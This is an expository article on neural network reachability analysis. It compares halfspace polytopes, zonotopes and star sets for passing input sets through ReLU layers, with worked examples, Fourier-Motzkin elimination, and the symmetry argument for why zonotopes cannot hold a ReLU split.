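# Star sets compared with halfspace polytopes and zonotopes for neural network reachability

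## What a set must do to pass through a ReLU network

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves as required on every input in some range, whereas testing can only try a finite sample. One method is reachability analysis, in which a program passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer, and then examines the set of outputs. This requires representing sets of infinitely many points in a finite amount of memory. Halfspace polytopes, zonotopes and star sets are the three common representations, and the choice affects how exact the answer is and how long it takes to compute.

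Much of the work on this problem uses one test case, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft known as ACAS Xu. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers compressed a 2-gigabyte lookup table of manoeuvre advice into 45 small neural networks that take up 3 megabytes. The compression is lossy, so the networks need to be checked to make sure they still give sensible advice, such as to turn when two aircraft approach head-on. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six layers of 50 neurons.

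### The network and the safety question

A feed-forward network computes its output in a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Layer i takes the output vector y of the layer before it, multiplies it by a weight matrix W_i and adds a bias vector b_i:

x = W_i y + b_i

This step is an affine map. The layer then applies an activation function separately to each coordinate of x, which belongs to one neuron. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

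Let NN be the function computed by the whole network, I the set of inputs under study, and U the set of outputs specified as unsafe. The reachable set, {NN(y) : y in I}, contains every output the network can produce from I. The network is safe on I if the reachable set and U have no point in common.

Bak and colleagues assume that both I and U are given as lists of linear inequalities. This assumption covers an example from *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in which an image classifier should keep its label when the image is changed slightly. The input set is then a small box around one image. The classifier fails if some rival label j scores at least as high as the correct label i. For each j, this is the single linear inequality y_j ≥ y_i, so a program can test the rival labels one at a time.

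### How one neuron bends a set

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Affine maps preserve convexity, but applying ReLU to even a single neuron can break it.

For example, a layer might have one input t, between -1 and 1, and two neurons that receive t and t + 2. Before the activation function, the possible pairs of values form a straight segment from (-1, 1) to (1, 3). The second value is always positive, so ReLU does not change it. Where t is positive, the first value does not change either, so the part of the segment from (0, 2) to (1, 3) stays the same. Where t is negative, ReLU sets the first value to zero, which moves the rest of the segment onto the vertical axis, between (0, 1) and (0, 2). The output is a line from (0, 1) to (1, 3) with a bend at (0, 2), and the point halfway between its ends, (0.5, 2), is not on it.

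Some sets stay convex after a split. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, illustrates the operation on the square with both coordinates between -1 and 1. Applying ReLU to the first coordinate keeps the right half of the square and flattens the left half onto the edge where the two meet, so the result is convex. A verifier can't assume that every set will stay convex.

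Polytopes, zonotopes and star sets with linear constraints are all convex, so no single one of them can represent the bent line exactly.

Exact analysis keeps the two straight stretches as separate sets and carries both forward. Whenever another neuron can take either sign on one of these pieces, that piece splits again. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that the output set of a layer with n neurons is a union of polyhedra (sets cut out by finitely many linear inequalities), with at most one for each of the 2^n possible sign patterns. A theorem in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) covers the whole network. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, every layer is affine, so the network is one affine map on the polyhedron of inputs that produce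 those signs.

Over-approximation replaces the bent line with a single convex set that contains it. The smallest such set is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Suppose the unsafe set consists of all outputs with first coordinate at least 0.4 and second coordinate at most 2.2. The network is safe, because every point on the bent line with first coordinate at least 0.4 has second coordinate at least 2.4. But the triangle contains (0.5, 2), which is in the unsafe set, so the triangle alone is not enough to prove the network safe. If the triangle had missed the unsafe set, it would have been enough, since every real output lies inside it. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Exact analysis is sound and complete, while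 over-approximation on its own is only sound.

### The enumeration algorithm

Bak and colleagues describe exact analysis as a loop over a waiting list. Each entry on the list is a set, together with the layer it has reached and the next neuron to process. The list starts with one entry, the input set, placed before the first layer. The program then repeats the following steps.

1. Take an entry off the list. If its set is about to enter a new layer, apply that layer's affine map.
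2. Find out which signs the next neuron's value x_i can take on the set.
3. If x_i is never negative, leave the set as it is. If x_i is never positive, replace x_i by zero throughout the set.
4. If both signs occur, make a copy. Cut the original down to the part with x_i ≥ 0. Cut the copy down to the part with x_i ≤ 0, and there replace x_i by zero.
5. Put the resulting set or sets back on the list, one neuron further along.

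When a set comes off the list with no layers left to pass, the program checks whether it intersects U. If it does, the network is unsafe and the program stops. If the list empties first, the network is safe. The loop must end because every set that returns to the list is further through the network than when it was removed. On the two-neuron layer above, the program splits the segment at the first neuron, finds the second neuron positive on both pieces, tests each piece against U, and correctly reports that the network is safe.

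Each set that reaches the output corresponds to one path through the network, which is one choice of sign for every neuron. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N paths. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the limit is about 2 × 10^90, and the method is usable only because most sign patterns never occur. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 sets for one ACAS Xu network, 60 of which reached the unsafe region of a property they had chosen for the demonstration. Bak and colleagues report 338,600 paths on a harder instance, with the same count from their own program, nnenum, and the older NNV. The count also depends heavily on the size of the input set. For one ACAS Xu property, the input set is the entire input space, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

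A better set representation won't shrink these numbers. The network and the input set fix which sign patterns occur, and a program that follows this algorithm without error visits all of them unless it finds a violation first. The representation decides what each visit costs. That cost comes down to six operations:

| Operation | When it occurs | What an exact result is |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Once, at the start | The input set I, written in the chosen form |
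| Affine map | Whenever a set enters a layer | All points Wx + b with x in the set |
| Neuron bounds | At each neuron | The smallest and largest value of x_i on the set |
| Half-space constraint | Twice at each split | The part of the set with x_i ≥ 0, or with x_i ≤ 0 |
| Setting a coordinate to zero | Whenever x_i is negative or zero on the whole set | The same points with x_i replaced by 0 |
| Test against the unsafe set | Once for each finished piece | Whether any point of the set lies in U |

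The algorithm only has to determine the possible signs of x_i, usually by computing its lower and upper bounds. Setting a coordinate to zero is an affine map (multiply by the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry changed to 0), so any representation that supports affine maps also supports this operation.

A representation suits exact analysis if it can do all six exactly and with a tolerable amount of computation. According to Bak and colleagues, halfspace polytopes have no known efficient method for general affine maps in high dimensions, and zonotopes fail on the half-space constraint.

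### Four ways to write down a square

The unit square, all points (x_1, x_2) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, is simple enough to write out in every form.

A halfspace polytope is a bounded set of the form {x : Ax ≤ d}. Each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of d, gives one linear inequality, and the set contains the points that satisfy all of them. The inequalities x_1 ≤ 1, -x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 ≤ 1 and -x_2 ≤ 0 define the unit square, so the rows of A are (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1), and d = (1, 0, 1, 0). Substituting a point into the inequalities shows whether it belongs to the set.

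The vertex description specifies the same polytope by its corners v_1, ..., v_k. The polytope is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages λ_1 v_1 + ... + λ_k v_k whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The square's corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Computing all the corners from the inequalities is called vertex enumeration.

A zonotope is a set {c + Gα : every α_j in [-1, 1]}, where the vector c is its centre and the columns of the matrix G are its generators. Each of its points can be reached from the centre by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by at most the generator's full length. The square has centre (½, ½) and generators (½, 0) and (0, ½). Adding a third generator (½, ½) would stretch it along the diagonal into a hexagon. Replacing α with -α reflects a point through the centre, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and even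 a triangle cannot be one.

A star set is a set of the form {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}. Like a zonotope, it is the image of a set under an affine map, with V in place of G, but α can range over any polytope instead of only a box. The entries of α are the predicate variables, and Cα ≤ d are the constraints on them. Liu and colleagues describe the star set as a generalization of the zonotope. The condition that α_j lies in [-1, 1] is the same as the two inequalities α_j ≤ 1 and -α_j ≤ 1, so a zonotope with p generators is a star set with V = G and 2p constraints. For example, the square is the star set with c = (½, ½), V equal to half the identity matrix, and the four constraints α_1 ≤ 1, -α_1 ≤ 1, α_2 ≤ 1 and -α_2 ≤ 1.

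Halfspace polytopes convert even more easily. The polytope {x : Ax ≤ d} is the star with c = 0, V the identity matrix and C = A, because x = α under these choices. For the same square, this gives a second star whose constraints are the four original inequalities with α written for x. The conversion also handles the first operation in the table, since it only copies the inequalities that define the input set.

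Every star set with bounded constraints is also a bounded polytope, because the affine image of a bounded polytope is a bounded polytope. Such star sets therefore describe exactly the same shapes as halfspace polytopes, while zonotopes describe only some of them. A polytope's inequalities apply directly to the coordinates of the current layer, whereas a star's inequalities apply to α, and c and V map α to those coordinates. In exact analysis, the predicate variables remain the original network inputs through every layer. In the two-neuron layer, for example, both segments of the bent line are stars in the single variable t, one with t between 0 and 1 and the other with t between -1 and 0.

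Stars came from the analysis of linear control systems. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) introduced them in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*. In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) loosened the definition to allow any number of columns in V and handled systems of up to 10,914 dimensions. Tran and colleagues first used stars on neural networks in 2019. The original definition allowed any condition on α, so a star could also be a disc or even a non-convex set, but work on ReLU networks uses only linear constraints. *NNV3* (2026), which describes the latest version of the NNV tool, still builds several specialized set types from one template with an "anchor" c, a "generator basis" V and linear constraints on α.

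### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints, for instance maximizing w·α subject to Cα ≤ d. Over the unit square, the maximum of x_1 + 2x_2 is 3, at the corner (1, 1). When the constraints describe a bounded, non-empty set, at least one corner is optimal, but a solver doesn't have to list the corners to find it. The simplex method, for example, moves from corner to neighbouring corner until the value can't improve. The same solvers also determine whether the constraints have any solution, which is called a feasibility problem.

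For a star set, the enumeration algorithm uses linear programs to bound neuron values and to test against the unsafe set U. The value x_i at a neuron equals c_i plus the i-th row of V times α. This is a linear function of α, so minimizing and maximizing it over Cα ≤ d gives the exact neuron bounds. The test against U is a feasibility problem. The program rewrites the inequalities of U in terms of α, adds them to the star's own constraints, and checks whether any α satisfies them all. If the original input set is represented as a star with c = 0 and V the identity, any such α is itself a network input that leads to an unsafe output, and running the network on it can confirm the violation. One such linear program is usually quick to solve, but a plain implementation solves up to two of them for every neuron on every piece.

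## Affine maps and half-space cuts, worked out for polytopes and stars

The enumeration algorithm changes a set either by applying an affine map or by cutting it with a half-space. The affine maps include the layer's own map and the one that sets a coordinate to zero. Halfspace polytopes and star sets are both closed under these operations, meaning the result is always another set of the same kind. They differ in how much work it takes to write down the result.

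A small layer shows the difference. It has two inputs, each between -1 and 1, a bias of zero, and a weight matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), so its two neurons receive the sum and the difference of the inputs. W sends the corners (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) of the input square to (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, -2) and (-2, 0), respectively. Before ReLU, the possible pairs of values therefore fill the diamond with these four new corners.

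### Both operations on a star

Let the star be {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}. For any α, the affine map with matrix W and bias b gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

The α that gave a point before the map now gives that point's image, so letting α range over the same constraints produces exactly the image set. The result is a star with centre Wc + b and matrix WV, and C and d are unchanged. The proof holds for any W, whether it is invertible, adds dimensions or removes them.

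For the cut, suppose the program wants to keep only the points x with hx ≤ g, where h is a row vector and g a number. Substituting x = c + Vα gives h(c + Vα) ≤ g, which rearranges to

(hV)α ≤ g - hc

This is one linear inequality on α, so the program adds it as a new row of C and d and leaves c and V unchanged. If the columns of V are linearly dependent, several values of α can give the same point x. The cut is still correct because these values all give the same hx, so the new row keeps or removes them together.

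Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) give both proofs in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) teaches the same arithmetic for what it calls polyhedra. In one of its examples, x = 1 + 2α_1 + 3α_2 and y = α_1 + α_2. Combining the coefficients gives 3x + 2y = 3 + 8α_1 + 11α_2, and the inequalities on α stay the same.

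The cut is even simpler for a ReLU split, because the program only has to copy a row it already has. The condition x_i ≤ 0 becomes (row i of V)α ≤ -c_i, and x_i ≥ 0 becomes -(row i of V)α ≤ c_i. To set x_i to zero on the negative half, the program overwrites c_i and row i of V with zeros.

For the example layer, the input square is the star with c = 0, V the identity matrix and four constraints that keep α_1 and α_2 between -1 and 1. The steps up to the first neuron are as follows.

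| Set | V, row by row | Constraints besides the original four |
|---|---|---|
| Input square | (1, 0), (0, 1) | None |
| Diamond | (1, 1), (1, -1) | None |
| Half with x_1 ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, -1) | -α_1 - α_2 ≤ 0 |
| Half with x_1 ≤ 0, before flattening | (1, 1), (1, -1) | α_1 + α_2 ≤ 0 |
| Half with x_1 ≤ 0, after flattening | (0, 0), (1, -1) | α_1 + α_2 ≤ 0 |

The centre c is zero throughout. The positive half is the triangle with corners (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, -2). The negative half starts as the mirror image of that triangle and ends as the segment from (0, -2) to (0, 2).

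These steps require only multiplication and copying. Between two hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, W is 50 × 50 and V is 50 × 5, so computing WV takes 12,500 multiplications. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes affine maps of stars as fast and half-space cuts as needing little computation.

### Both operations on a halfspace polytope

Cutting a halfspace polytope is even easier than cutting a star. The inequality hx ≤ g is already written in the polytope's coordinates, so the program appends h to A as a new row and g to d as a new entry, both unchanged.

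Affine maps are the difficult operation because a program has to find the inequalities that define the image. For their proof about output sets, Xiang and colleagues needed only the fact that the image of a polyhedron is a polyhedron. Let the polytope before the map be {y : Ay ≤ d}, and let x = Wy + b. There are three cases.

**W is invertible.** Then y = W⁻¹(x - b), and substituting this into Ay ≤ d gives AW⁻¹(x - b) ≤ d. The image has as many inequalities as the original. In the example, the inverse gives y_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/2 and y_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/2, so the four sides of the square become the four sides of the diamond:

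- x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2
- -x_1 - x_2 ≤ 2
- x_1 - x_2 ≤ 2
- -x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2

**W is injective but not square.** In this case W sends different points to different points in a space of higher dimension, so it has a left inverse, a matrix L with LW equal to the identity. A point x is in the image exactly when AL(x - b) ≤ d and WL(x - b) = x - b. If x = Wy + b for some y in the polytope, then L(x - b) = y, and both conditions hold. Conversely, if both conditions hold, then y = L(x - b) is in the polytope and Wy + b = x. The program can store each equation in the second condition as two opposite inequalities.

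For example, the first layer of a small network in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, by Tran, Musau and colleagues, computes 2y_1 + 0.5, y_1 - y_2 - 1 and y_1 + y_2 - 0.5 from two inputs. The image of the input square is a flat parallelogram in three dimensions, and every point on it satisfies x_1 = x_2 + x_3 + 2. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network maps 5 inputs to 50 neurons, so if its matrix is injective, the image satisfies 45 independent equations.

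If W loses a dimension, there is a nonzero vector v with Wv = 0, so W maps all points that differ by a multiple of v to the same point. A point x is in the image if at least one of the points mapped to it lies in the polytope. To express this condition as inequalities on x, the program has to eliminate the unknown position along v.

Setting an inactive neuron i to zero always falls under this last case. The matrix for this step has a 0 in its i-th diagonal entry, so it maps the i-th unit vector to zero and has neither an inverse nor a left inverse. Every ReLU split therefore requires a polytope program to apply a map that loses a dimension, even if all the network's weight matrices are invertible.

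The 0 in the matrix for ReLU's negative half makes the matrix non-invertible, which rules out substitution. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small positive number γ instead of setting them to 0. It still needs splits, but the matrix that Antal and colleagues use for its negative half has γ in place of the 0. That matrix is invertible, so a polytope program could handle that half by substitution.

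Under ordinary ReLU, some sets also allow a shortcut. If the polytope satisfies an equation that involves x_i, the program can solve that equation for x_i and substitute. The parallelogram above satisfies x_1 = x_2 + x_3 + 2, so substitution eliminates x_1. The shortcut doesn't work for the diamond, which is full-dimensional and so satisfies no such equation.

The documentation of a Julia library for set computations, JuliaReach's *Polyhedra (AbstractPolyhedron)*, lists six algorithms for mapping a polyhedron, including inversion, elimination and two that use vertices. By default, the mapping function checks whether the matrix is invertible.

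### Fourier-Motzkin elimination

Fourier-Motzkin elimination removes a variable by working directly on the inequalities. According to *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018), Joseph Fourier proposed it in 1827 and Theodore Motzkin independently in 1936. To eliminate x_i, the program solves each inequality that contains x_i for x_i, which gives an upper or lower bound depending on the sign of the coefficient. A suitable x_i exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so the program replaces these inequalities with one new inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound. It keeps the inequalities without x_i.

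The negative half of the diamond has five inequalities: the four sides and x_1 ≤ 0. Solving them for x_1 gives three upper bounds (2 - x_2, 2 + x_2 and 0) and two lower bounds (-2 - x_2 and x_2 - 2), so there are six pairs of one upper and one lower bound.

| Lower bound on x_1 | Upper bound on x_1 | New inequality |
|---|---|---|
| -2 - x_2 | 2 - x_2 | -2 ≤ 2, always true |
| -2 - x_2 | 2 + x_2 | x_2 ≥ -2 |
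| -2 - x_2 | 0 | x_2 ≥ -2 |
| x_2 - 2 | 2 - x_2 | x_2 ≤ 2 |
| x_2 - 2 | 2 + x_2 | -2 ≤ 2, always true |
| x_2 - 2 | 0 | x_2 ≤ 2 |

The five inequalities have become six, but only two different bounds matter, x_2 ≥ -2 and x_2 ≤ 2. Together with the equation x_1 = 0, they describe the flattened half, the same segment the star program produced by writing zeros into one row.

In general, q upper bounds and r lower bounds produce qr new inequalities. With p inequalities in total, this product is largest when half are upper bounds and half are lower bounds, which gives about p²/4. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (2026) states the limit for one step as the larger of p and p²/4 rounded down. The example has p = 5 and reaches this limit, which is 6.

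A layer can have many inactive neurons, and each needs its own elimination. Starting from 10 inequalities, there can be up to 25 after one elimination, 156 after two and 6,084 after three. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* also shows that most of the added inequalities are redundant. By its bound, at most 385 are needed after the third elimination.

A program therefore has to remove redundant inequalities as it goes. Leonid Khachiyan explained how to do this with linear programs, which reduces the running time from doubly to singly exponential. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* replaces the linear programs with matrix arithmetic. Both methods add work after an elimination step that a star doesn't need.

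### Passing through the vertices

The other way to eliminate a variable is to switch from inequalities to corners. An affine map sends a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so the image of a polytope is the convex hull of the images of its corners. Liu and colleagues use this in their implementation of ExactReach, their name for the method of Xiang and colleagues. Their program computes the corners, maps each one, and computes the inequalities of the convex hull. They note that ExactReach also works with stars and that the linear map requires less computation with stars, but they implemented only the polytope version, for simplicity.

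The negative half of the diamond has corners (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Setting the first coordinate to zero sends them to (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, -2). The point (0, 0) is no longer a corner, and the convex hull of the other two is the segment again.

Enumerating a polytope's vertices is easy in the plane but takes much more computation in higher dimensions, where even a box has 2^n vertices. The program must then convert the vertices back to inequalities, because the next cut is simple only in that form. In *NNV*, which describes the software, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) name computationally demanding affine maps and the repeated conversion between inequalities and vertices as the main obstacles to scaling the polytope method.

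Stars avoid both routes by keeping the kind of unknown that a polytope program would have to eliminate. In a star, this unknown is the α that produces a point x, and a star program does the remaining computations over α instead of x.

This is a disadvantage when we need inequalities on x itself, for instance to describe the exact boundary of a reachable set. It also makes some simple checks harder. Testing whether a point belongs to a polytope only requires substituting it into the inequalities, but for a star it generally requires solving a feasibility problem to find a suitable α.

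### The second neuron

After the first neuron, the waiting list for the example contains a triangle and a vertical segment, and the second neuron splits both at x_2 = 0. The upper halves stay as they are. The lower half of the triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, -2), flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the lower half of the vertical segment shrinks to a single point. This leaves four pieces, one for each combination of signs.

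| Signs of x_1 and x_2 before ReLU | V, row by row | Outputs | Inputs that produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (1, 1), (1, -1) | Triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | Right quarter of the square |
| +, - | (1, 1), (0, 0) | Segment (0, 0) to (2, 0) | Top quarter |
| -, + | (0, 0), (1, -1) | Segment (0, 0) to (0, 2) | Bottom quarter |
| -, - | (0, 0), (0, 0) | Point (0, 0) | Left quarter |

The two diagonals of the input square separate the quarters. Each star has six constraints, the original four plus one for each of the two neurons. The star whose output is the single point (0, 0) also has six, because its constraints describe the quarter of the input square that maps to that point.

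The two segments and the point all lie inside the triangle, so the triangle alone is the reachable set. A polytope program can take advantage of this. In Tran and colleagues' parallel algorithm for polytopes, the program checks after each split whether the flattened half lies inside the positive half, and deletes it if so. On the example it would delete the vertical segment after the first neuron and the horizontal one after the second, and finish with one piece instead of four. The enumeration algorithm has no such step, and neither does the exact star algorithm that Tran and colleagues published in the same year. (A diamond is also a zonotope, but none of the three triangles above is one, which is why zonotopes fail at the first cut.)

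Deleting a piece contained in another can't change the safety result, since the containing piece includes any unsafe output in the deleted one. But the deletion loses track of which inputs led to the outputs in the deleted piece.

### From unsafe outputs back to inputs

Suppose the unsafe set consists of all outputs with x_1 ≥ 1.5. The two pieces with x_1 = 0 do not intersect it. On the triangle and the horizontal segment, x_1 equals α_1 + α_2, so the test adds the constraint α_1 + α_2 ≥ 1.5 to both stars. Because α is still the network input, the constraints describe exactly the inputs that cause a violation. These inputs form a triangle in one corner of the input square, with vertices (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5).

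The line α_1 = α_2 divides that small triangle in half, and each star contains one of the halves. A star program that deleted the horizontal segment because it lies inside the output triangle would still report the network as unsafe, but it would find only half of the inputs responsible.

Tran and colleagues' star paper states the general result for an input star {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}. The program intersects each output star with the unsafe set and combines the constraints on α from that intersection with the input star's c and V. The union of the resulting stars is the complete set of inputs with unsafe outputs. This holds because an input c + Vα whose α satisfies the constraints of output star i produces the output c_i + V_iα, where c_i and V_i are that star's own center and basis. That output is unsafe exactly when α also satisfies the inequalities added by the intersection.

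Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, tried this on a network that controls a heater. Its two inputs are the temperature and whether the heater is on. When the heater is on and the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees, the network should output 0 to switch it off. Exact analysis produced four stars and found a violation. The program then constructed the complete set of bad inputs, picked one and ran the network on it. The network output 15, the value for switching the heater on.

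Over-approximation doesn't offer the same guarantee. On the heater network it produced a single star with five predicate variables, two for the inputs and three for approximate neuron values that any actual input may not produce. When this star intersected the unsafe set, the program couldn't determine whether the violation was real.

A halfspace polytope has only the coordinates of the current layer, so an unsafe point in it doesn't identify the input it came from. A polytope program could store the affine map from the inputs with each set, along with the constraints that the splits place on the inputs, but it would then be storing the same information as a star.

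### Control loops

The shared α matters even more when a network controls a physical system, usually called the plant. At each time step the network reads the plant's state s and returns a control input u. For a linear plant, the next state is Es + Fu for some fixed matrices E and F. If s = c + Vα and u = c_u + V_uα, with the same α in both, then

Es + Fu = (Ec + Fc_u) + (EV + FV_u)α

The next state is again a star in the same α, and each state remains paired with the control input that the network computed for it. When a ReLU split adds a constraint on α, the constraint narrows both s and u.

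Separate polytopes for s and u would lose this pairing. For example, let s be a number between -1 and 1, let the controller return u = -s, and let the next state be s + u. The true next state is always 0, which is also what the stars give. With separate sets, we know only that s and u are each between -1 and 1, so their sum could be anything from -2 to 2. After another step the range is -4 to 4, and it keeps doubling although the real system is at rest. A single polytope over s and u together would preserve the pairing, but computing the next state from it means eliminating variables again.

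Tran and colleagues make the same argument in the 2020 NNV paper. They report that propagating polytopes through a control loop can make the computed set far too large, and that stars can avoid this for linear plants because the state and the control input share predicate variables. The algebra supports this claim but doesn't extend to nonlinear plants, whose next state is generally not of the form c + Vα. For these, NNV switches to a zonotope-based over-approximation of the plant.

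The paper's example is a cruise controller that must keep a safe distance when the car in front suddenly brakes. With a linear plant, the system was unsafe if the car in front started at less than 27 metres per second. The exact star method can return all the starting conditions that lead to a violation.

### Operation by operation

| Operation | Halfspace polytope {x : Ax ≤ d} | Star set {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d} |
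|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Copy the inequalities of the input set | Copy them as constraints on α, with c = 0 and V the identity |
| Affine map, W invertible | Substitute the inverse into every inequality | Replace c by Wc + b and V by WV |
| Affine map, W injective but not square | Substitute a left inverse and add equations | Same as above |
| Affine map, W loses a dimension | Eliminate variables or pass through the vertices | Same as above |
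| Neuron bounds | Up to two linear programs over x | Up to two linear programs over α |
| Half-space constraint hx ≤ g | Add the row hx ≤ g | Add the row (hV)α ≤ g - hc |
| Setting x_i to zero | Eliminate x_i, then add x_i = 0 | Write zeros into c_i and row i of V |
| Test against the unsafe set | Add its inequalities and solve a feasibility problem | Rewrite its inequalities in α, add them and solve a feasibility problem |
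| Finding the inputs behind an unsafe output | Not possible from the set alone | Apply the input star's c and V to the same α |

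## Why a zonotope cannot hold a ReLU split

A zonotope passes through an affine map in the same way as a star: its centre c becomes Wc + b, its generator matrix G becomes WG, and α still ranges over the same box. Neuron bounds are simpler than for a star. The value x_i is largest when every α_j has the same sign as G_ij and smallest when every α_j has the opposite sign, so

l = c_i - Σ_j |G_ij| and u = c_i + Σ_j |G_ij|

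This needs no linear program. The trouble comes from the half-space constraints at each ReLU split.

The diamond from the two-neuron layer is the zonotope with c = 0 and G = W, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, -1). Both neurons range over [-2, 2], so both need a split.

### Symmetry

In the plane, a convex polygon is a zonotope exactly when it is symmetric about its centre. *Riesz bases of exponentials for convex polytopes with symmetric faces* (2019) quotes the general theorem that a polytope is a zonotope exactly when all its two-dimensional faces are centrally symmetric. A regular octahedron is symmetric about its centre, but its triangular faces are not centrally symmetric, so it is not a zonotope.

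Adding more generators doesn't solve this problem. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) notes that in three or more dimensions, zonotopes can't approximate every centrally symmetric convex set to any desired accuracy. For the ReLU split, the theorem's condition that every zonotope has a centre of symmetry is enough to show that any half without one is not a zonotope.

### The missing facet

Let Z be a full-dimensional zonotope in n dimensions, and suppose the hyperplane x_i = 0 passes through its interior. Let P be the part of Z with x_i ≥ 0. The cut surface, where x_i = 0, has dimension n - 1, and all of P lies on one side of it. It is therefore a facet (a face of dimension n - 1) of P, and it is perpendicular to the i-th coordinate axis.

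If P is symmetric about some point, reflection through that point sends this facet to a parallel facet at the opposite end of P, where x_i takes its largest value u. The cut removed only points with x_i < 0, so Z also has this facet at x_i = u.

Most zonotopes have no facet perpendicular to the x_i axis. For x_i to reach its maximum u, every α_j with G_ij ≠ 0 must be at an endpoint of its interval, so only the coefficients of generators with a zero in row i can vary. The points with x_i = u form a facet only if n - 1 of those generators are linearly independent. If row i has no zeros, there is only one such point.

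In the diamond, row 1 of G is (1, 1), so the only point with x_1 = 2 is the corner (2, 0). The cut at x_1 = 0 creates a side of length 4 from (0, -2) to (0, 2), and the positive half has no parallel side to match it. This half is a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so no zonotope can represent it exactly. The negative half is also a triangle, but ReLU flattens it to a vertical segment, which is a zonotope with one generator.

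### Cuts that do leave a zonotope

Tran and colleagues illustrate ReLU with the square whose coordinates both lie between -1 and 1. This example is misleading because the positive half of the square is still a zonotope. The square's generator matrix is the identity, so x_1 = α_1, and the cut x_1 ≥ 0 only shortens the interval for α_1 from [-1, 1] to [0, 1]. The positive half is therefore a rectangle with centre (½, 0) and generators (½, 0) and (0, 1).

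The same thing happens whenever row i of G has only one non-zero entry, G_ij. The cut then restricts only α_j. Bak and colleagues point out that an affine image of any box, with any interval for each α_j, is still an ordinary zonotope, because moving the centre and shortening the generators restores the intervals to [-1, 1]. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a star whose constraints are all intervals. A ReLU split adds an interval constraint only if row i has a single non-zero entry.

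The cut also leaves a zonotope if all the generators with non-zero entries in row i are parallel, because they can merge into one. There are no other exceptions. At the end of P where x_i = u, only the generators with a zero in row i can vary. They can vary just as freely on the cut surface, where two non-parallel generators with non-zero entries can also vary together if their effects on x_i cancel. This makes the cut surface wider than the opposite end in at least one direction, so the remaining piece is not a zonotope, whose opposite ends are reflections of each other and have equal widths.

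For example, the generators (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, -1) form a hexagon with vertical sides of length 2 at x_1 = -2 and x_1 = 2. The hexagon is 6 high at x_1 = 0, so splitting it there produces two trapezoids.

The width argument doesn't require Z to be full-dimensional. This matters because an ACAS Xu network maps a box of at most five dimensions into a space of 50. After the first affine map, row i of G contains the weights of neuron i, each multiplied by half the width of the corresponding input interval. The one-entry exception therefore occurs only if neuron i responds to just one of the varying inputs, and neurons in a fully connected layer normally have nonzero weights on all of them.

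### Symmetry and convexity are separate problems

A single polytope, star or zonotope cannot exactly represent a non-convex ReLU image. Splitting the input set solves this, but the pieces of a split zonotope are usually not zonotopes because they lack central symmetry.

Either problem can occur without the other. The bent line from (0, 1) through (0, 2) to (1, 3) is not convex, but each of its two straight pieces is a zonotope with one generator, so a program could represent the line exactly as two zonotopes. The diamond's image under ReLU is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is convex, so one polytope or star could represent the whole image, but no single zonotope could.

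### The parallelogram relaxation

Zonotope verifiers usually enclose the output of each neuron instead of splitting. An earlier method by Gehr and colleagues relied on joining zonotopes. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, describes this operation as imprecise and computationally demanding. Their tool DeepZ, introduced in 2018, replaced it with a formula for each neuron.

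Let x be the neuron's value before ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let y = max(x, 0). The graph of ReLU on [l, u] runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). DeepZ encloses it between two parallel lines:

λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x - l), where λ = u/(u - l)

The lower line touches the graph at (0, 0), and the upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with the vertical lines at x = l and x = u, they form a parallelogram. To write it as a zonotope, the program adds a new variable α_new between -1 and 1:

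y = λx + μ + μ α_new, where μ = -ul/(2(u - l))

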